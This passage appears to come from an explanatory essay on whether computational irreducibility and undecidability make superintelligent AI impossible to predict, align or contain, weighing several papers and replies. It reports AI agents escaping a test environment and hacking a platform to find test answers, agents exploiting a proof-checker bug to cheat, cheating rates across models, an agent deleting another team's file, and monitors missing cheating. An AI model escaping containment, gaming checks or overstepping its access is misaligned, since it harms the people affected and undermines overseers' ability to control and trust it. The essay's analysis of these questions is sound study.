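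The example also bears on Wolfram's point that AI cannot foresee everything. A strong chess player can't foresee the whole game either, because it could continue in far too many ways, but can win by seeing further than the opponent. Intelligence wouldn't help an AI bet on a fair lottery, because neither side can predict the draw. But where some foresight is possible, the side with more of it has an advantage, even if both are far from perfect. So a limit on foresight that applies equally to people and AIs gives people little protection.

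### Whether an arbitrary goal is lethal

The chess forecast depends on knowing that the stronger player is trying to win. The formula would be useless if she wanted to lose or to arrange her pieces in a pretty pattern. The forecast also depends on ratings from many earlier games. Nobody knows what goal a future superintelligence would have, and there is no record of earlier conflicts between humanity and superintelligences from which to calculate a rating.

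Predicting a disaster without knowing the AI's goal requires an argument that nearly any goal would be dangerous if a capable enough system pursued it. The usual argument is that almost every goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power, and without people who might switch the system off. An AI could therefore come into conflict with people even if harming them is not its goal. If this is right, the AI forecast can rely on these shared incentives, just as the chess forecast relies on the player's aim of winning. If many goals can be satisfied with modest resources, or if future AIs do not pursue goals this persistently, the forecast loses most of its support.

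In his 2023 essay, Wolfram expects a future "civilization of AIs" to operate more like nature than like a person with a plan, so people may no longer be able to describe what it does in terms of goals they recognise. He thinks nature is enough in equilibrium with people that it is unlikely to wipe them out, but he accepts that AIs are new and may be different. Even a system without recognisable goals could be dangerous, as a hurricane is. And if irreducibility prevents people from predicting what goals an AI will develop, they also can't predict that those goals will be harmless.

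He also argues that no single "apex intelligence" can dominate everything else, because irreducibility implies that no system is best at everything. For any achievement, some other possible system can exceed it. For example, however long a Turing machine runs before stopping, another runs longer before it stops. He therefore expects an ecosystem of many AIs in the long run, but warns that the current tendency to centralise AI could be dangerous in the meantime.

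But the possibility of a better system does not guarantee that anyone will build it in time or that it will side with humanity. A chess player facing an opponent rated 800 points higher gains nothing from knowing that an even stronger player could exist. Several AIs might keep one another in check, which might benefit people, or they might reach an arrangement that excludes people. The absence of a best possible system does not make either outcome more likely.

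## Arguments that irreducible AI cannot be aligned or controlled

Wolfram argues that people can never rule out every surprise from a powerful AI. Some researchers go further and argue that nobody can reliably align or control such a system. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues call full alignment mathematically impossible and recommend a variety of competing AIs instead.

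1. An AI with general intelligence must be computationally universal, because a weaker system could not handle enough kinds of problem.
2. Universal systems behave irreducibly, so nobody can fully predict or control them from outside.
3. No set of constraints can therefore guarantee alignment, because whatever enforces the constraints has the same limits.
4. Since some misalignment is inevitable, people are safer with many AIs that have different goals and keep one another in check.

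### From universality to irreducibility

A general AI would plausibly be universal. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues contrast it with a system limited to Presburger arithmetic, which covers adding whole numbers but not multiplying them. A program can decide whether any given statement in Presburger arithmetic is true, but an AI that could reason about nothing else would not be much use. No real computer is strictly universal, because universality requires unlimited memory, but an AI that can write and run code comes close enough for most purposes.

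However, universality concerns what a system could do if given suitable instructions. A laptop is universal, but it only calculates when running a calculator program. Universality guarantees that every general method of prediction fails for some starting states, but a particular AI need not be in one of them.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues try to close this gap with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem states that any consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that a general AI will encounter such statements and have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable outcomes. But an AI that cannot prove something can still behave predictably. For example, it could search for a proof for an hour and, if it found none, report that and stop.

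They also use "irreducible" differently from Wolfram, to describe behaviour that nobody can reduce to understandable principles in order to control it. Rule 30 illustrates the difference. Anyone can understand its table of eight entries, but nobody knows a shortcut to its results.

### The halting problem

The claim that nobody can guarantee alignment relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in the 1930s that no single method can do this in every case. The proof uses a contrary program, like the one that rules out a general predictor. This program takes a program's text as input, uses a supposed halting checker to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When given its own text, the contrary program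 would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the undecidability of the halting problem to AI safety. They imagine a harm checker that can tell whether any program, run on any input, will harm people. For any program T and input I, they construct a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that does harm people. The new program is harmful exactly if T halts on I. A harm checker that was always right would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

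"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system can run any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. The paper concludes that no algorithm can contain the system, meaning block it whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

The requirement to let the AI act when it would do no harm is important, because a control system could err on the side of caution. A checker that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless never lets a harmful one through. The theorem implies only that this checker will also block some harmless programs. At the extreme, it might block everything and make the AI useless. The theorem does not establish how much a cautious checker would have to block in practice.

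Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment itself impossible in principle in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier draft of the paper. In the 2021 version, they limited this claim to "total containment" and added that an approximate checker could at best have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

The core of the argument is a general theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no single method can tell for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. But the theorem also rules out a method for recognising every program that plays chess, and people can still tell that some programs play chess.

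Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a program internally and whose outputs settle only if that program stops. No method can tell for every such agent whether its outputs will settle. The researchers extend this result to any LLM-based agent and add that steering an AI is impossible "for exactly the same reason".

Neither conclusion follows. The agent is hard to predict because it was designed around the halting problem, which does not show that an ordinary chatbot is also hard to predict. People can also control many processes they cannot predict. For example, a timer can cut a program off after an hour even if no one could have known whether the program would stop on its own.

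### Undecidable and irreducible

Undecidability is a different obstacle from irreducibility. Even if rule 30 is irreducible, about a trillion cell updates are enough to find the colour of its centre cell at step 1,000,000. Running a program, however, does not always settle whether it halts, because a program still going after a trillion steps might stop on the next one or never.

A question about a process can also be undecidable even if the process is not irreducible. Suppose we slow a universal machine so that it takes its kth real step at time 2ᵏ and only counts in between. By time 1,000,000 it has taken just 19 real steps, so we can find its state with very little computation. Whether it will ever stop is still undecidable.

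*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) conflates undecidability with irreducibility, arguing that the behaviour of autonomous systems is undecidable and that this makes them irreducible. The paper formally defines a process as irreducible if, for almost every input, the shortest program that turns the input into the result is about as long as the number of steps the process takes. Rule 30 cannot be irreducible by this definition, because a short program containing the rule gives the centre cell's colour at any step, even if it has to run for a very long time.

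It is undecidable in general whether a program will ever run a harmful routine, but one can find out whether it will do so within the next trillion steps by running a copy in isolation for that long. If the program is irreducible, this check takes about as many steps as the program itself, but a copy on a faster computer could still give a warning before the original runs the routine.

The larger difficulty is that a test copy of the AI needs the same input as the original. Alfonseca and colleagues treat the state of the world as a superintelligence's input, and nobody can feed next week's events into a test today. This would be a problem even if there were a faster way to compute what the AI would do with a given input.

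### Systems built for checking

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that a result about all possible programs does not prevent people from predicting a particular one. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Researchers have also verified that an operating system meets its specification. Programmers can write software to be easier to check, and CSER argues that the makers of an AI could do the same and build it so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. The reply works equally well against Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues.

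Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification, which uses proofs to show that software behaves as intended. They thought it could not help because it works only for very restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a universal programming language and respond to the whole state of the world. But it can still be possible to prove things about a particular program written in a universal language.

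Even a partly checkable system could be useful. Suppose an AI can spend money only through a small payment program that enforces a daily limit. If engineers verify the program and confirm that the AI cannot bypass it, they know that spending will stay within the limit even if the AI's own computations are irreducible. The AI could still do damage with a small payment or a persuasive message. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by Yudkowsky as evidence that even an AI that only answers questions might manipulate people.

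CSER's reply fits today's models poorly, because developers train them instead of writing their decision rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and developers do not usually design the result to be easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly argue that machine learning makes it harder to assume anything about how a superintelligence would eventually behave.

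These theorems do not make trained models undecidable. A neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so anyone with a copy can find out how it responds to a given prompt. But there are too many prompts to check them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts that are 100 pieces long. The theorems therefore allow for a provably safe trained model, but nobody knows how to prove that a model has a property as broad as being harmless. CSER itself accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

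Containment can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The halting problem isn't needed to explain this escape, because the environment had a way out.

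### A variety of competing AIs

If nobody can guarantee alignment, a variety of AIs might still make people safer. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose an ecosystem of AIs with different or partly overlapping goals, so that no single one dominates. They call this "agentic neurodivergence" and say the probability that all the AIs turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows.

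If each of five AIs independently has a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and it rises with every extra AI. Variety therefore helps only if the harmless AIs can stop a harmful one before it does serious damage.

The AIs may not fail independently either. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves suggest that shared biases in the training data may explain similarities between the models they tested. AIs can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a simulated mathematics conference at which one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert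 the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. This somewhat supports the idea that AIs can police one another, but the objectors could not penalise the cheats.

The proposal also assumes that people can give AIs suitably different goals, but the paper's main claim is that people cannot reliably control what an AI will do. If developers can choose goals well enough for variety to work, they may also be able to choose goals that make a single AI reasonably safe.

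The paper's experiment had language models debate contentious topics such as euthanasia and the exploitation of nature. A human acted as the provocateur in a group of commercial models, while two open models did so in a group of other open models. The open models changed their positions more and expressed a wider range of views, and the commercial models' guardrails seemed to make their positions more stable. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two groups faced different provocateurs. A debate cannot show whether one AI would stop another from doing harm. And if the guardrails did make the commercial models more stable, developers can steer AI at least to some extent.

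### Whether an AI can know its own limits

An AI may also be unable to tell how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, considers an agent that predicts a chaotic system from imprecise measurements. If the initial error is ε, the error after time t is at least about Cεe^(λt), where C is a constant and λ measures how quickly the system amplifies errors. The forecast stays within a tolerance δ until roughly

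T = (1/λ) ln(δ/(Cε)).

If errors double every day, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 3.3 days, and each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount.

Ganguly argues that no agent can work out its own horizon for every system of this kind. To do so, the agent would have to establish, for every possible starting state, how long its forecasts stay within the tolerance. Ganguly connects this task to the halting problem but gives only a proof sketch, which lacks a step-by-step construction like the one Alfonseca and colleagues give.

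Like the containment result, this one concerns all cases at once. For a single system whose λ and C are known, the formula gives the agent an estimate. The agent could also compare its past forecasts with what happened, as weather forecasters do, though a good record would not guarantee the next forecast. Ganguly suggests that the errors language models accumulate over long chains of reasoning may reflect the same limit, but calls this reading "illustrative rather than empirical".

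If Ganguly is right, a superintelligence could not always know how far to trust its own plans. That might make it more cautious, but it might also act on a bad forecast, so people cannot count on this limit to protect them.

### Measuring what AI systems do

Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligence would face limits from logic, complexity theory and physics, but they think we can infer little from these limits about what it could do in practice. Provably perfect chess would require a search too large for any computer, yet programs play extremely well using approximations. Showing that a task is out of reach in practice would require a proof that even good approximations are hard to find, and theorists know much less about that.

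They also appeal to irreducibility, suggesting that for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it. They conclude that predicting AI capabilities may require starting from measurements, with theory in support.

Researchers can measure how often AI agents cheat. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

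In 1,000 similar runs, Astra would probably cheat about 8 times and Flash about 628 times. A company can use these rates to choose between the models without being able to predict which runs will involve cheating, just as a chess player can predict who will win without predicting the moves. The large gap also suggests that developers' choices affect how often their models cheat, though the figures do not show which choices matter.

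A low average rate of cheating does not guarantee that Astra will never cheat. If the runs were independent and resembled the test, the chance that it would cheat at least once in 1,000 runs would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. That risk may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a lost file, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Measurements can also miss cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the cheating rates in the institute's tests as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that looks for cheating may overlook some of it. Genewein and colleagues add that automated tests mostly look for behaviour their designers expected, so agents under strong pressure to score well can find ways to cheat that the tests do not detect.

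Averages can change over time as well. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the performance of existing models and use to predict the performance of larger ones. Genewein and colleagues report that these predictions have often been remarkably accurate for models of the same family but have failed in other settings. For example, if the error rate of new models on some test halves every year for four years and then starts to halve every two months, anyone who extends the earlier trend will greatly underestimate the improvement. The rate at which today's models cheat could be just as poor a guide to how often next year's models will cheat.
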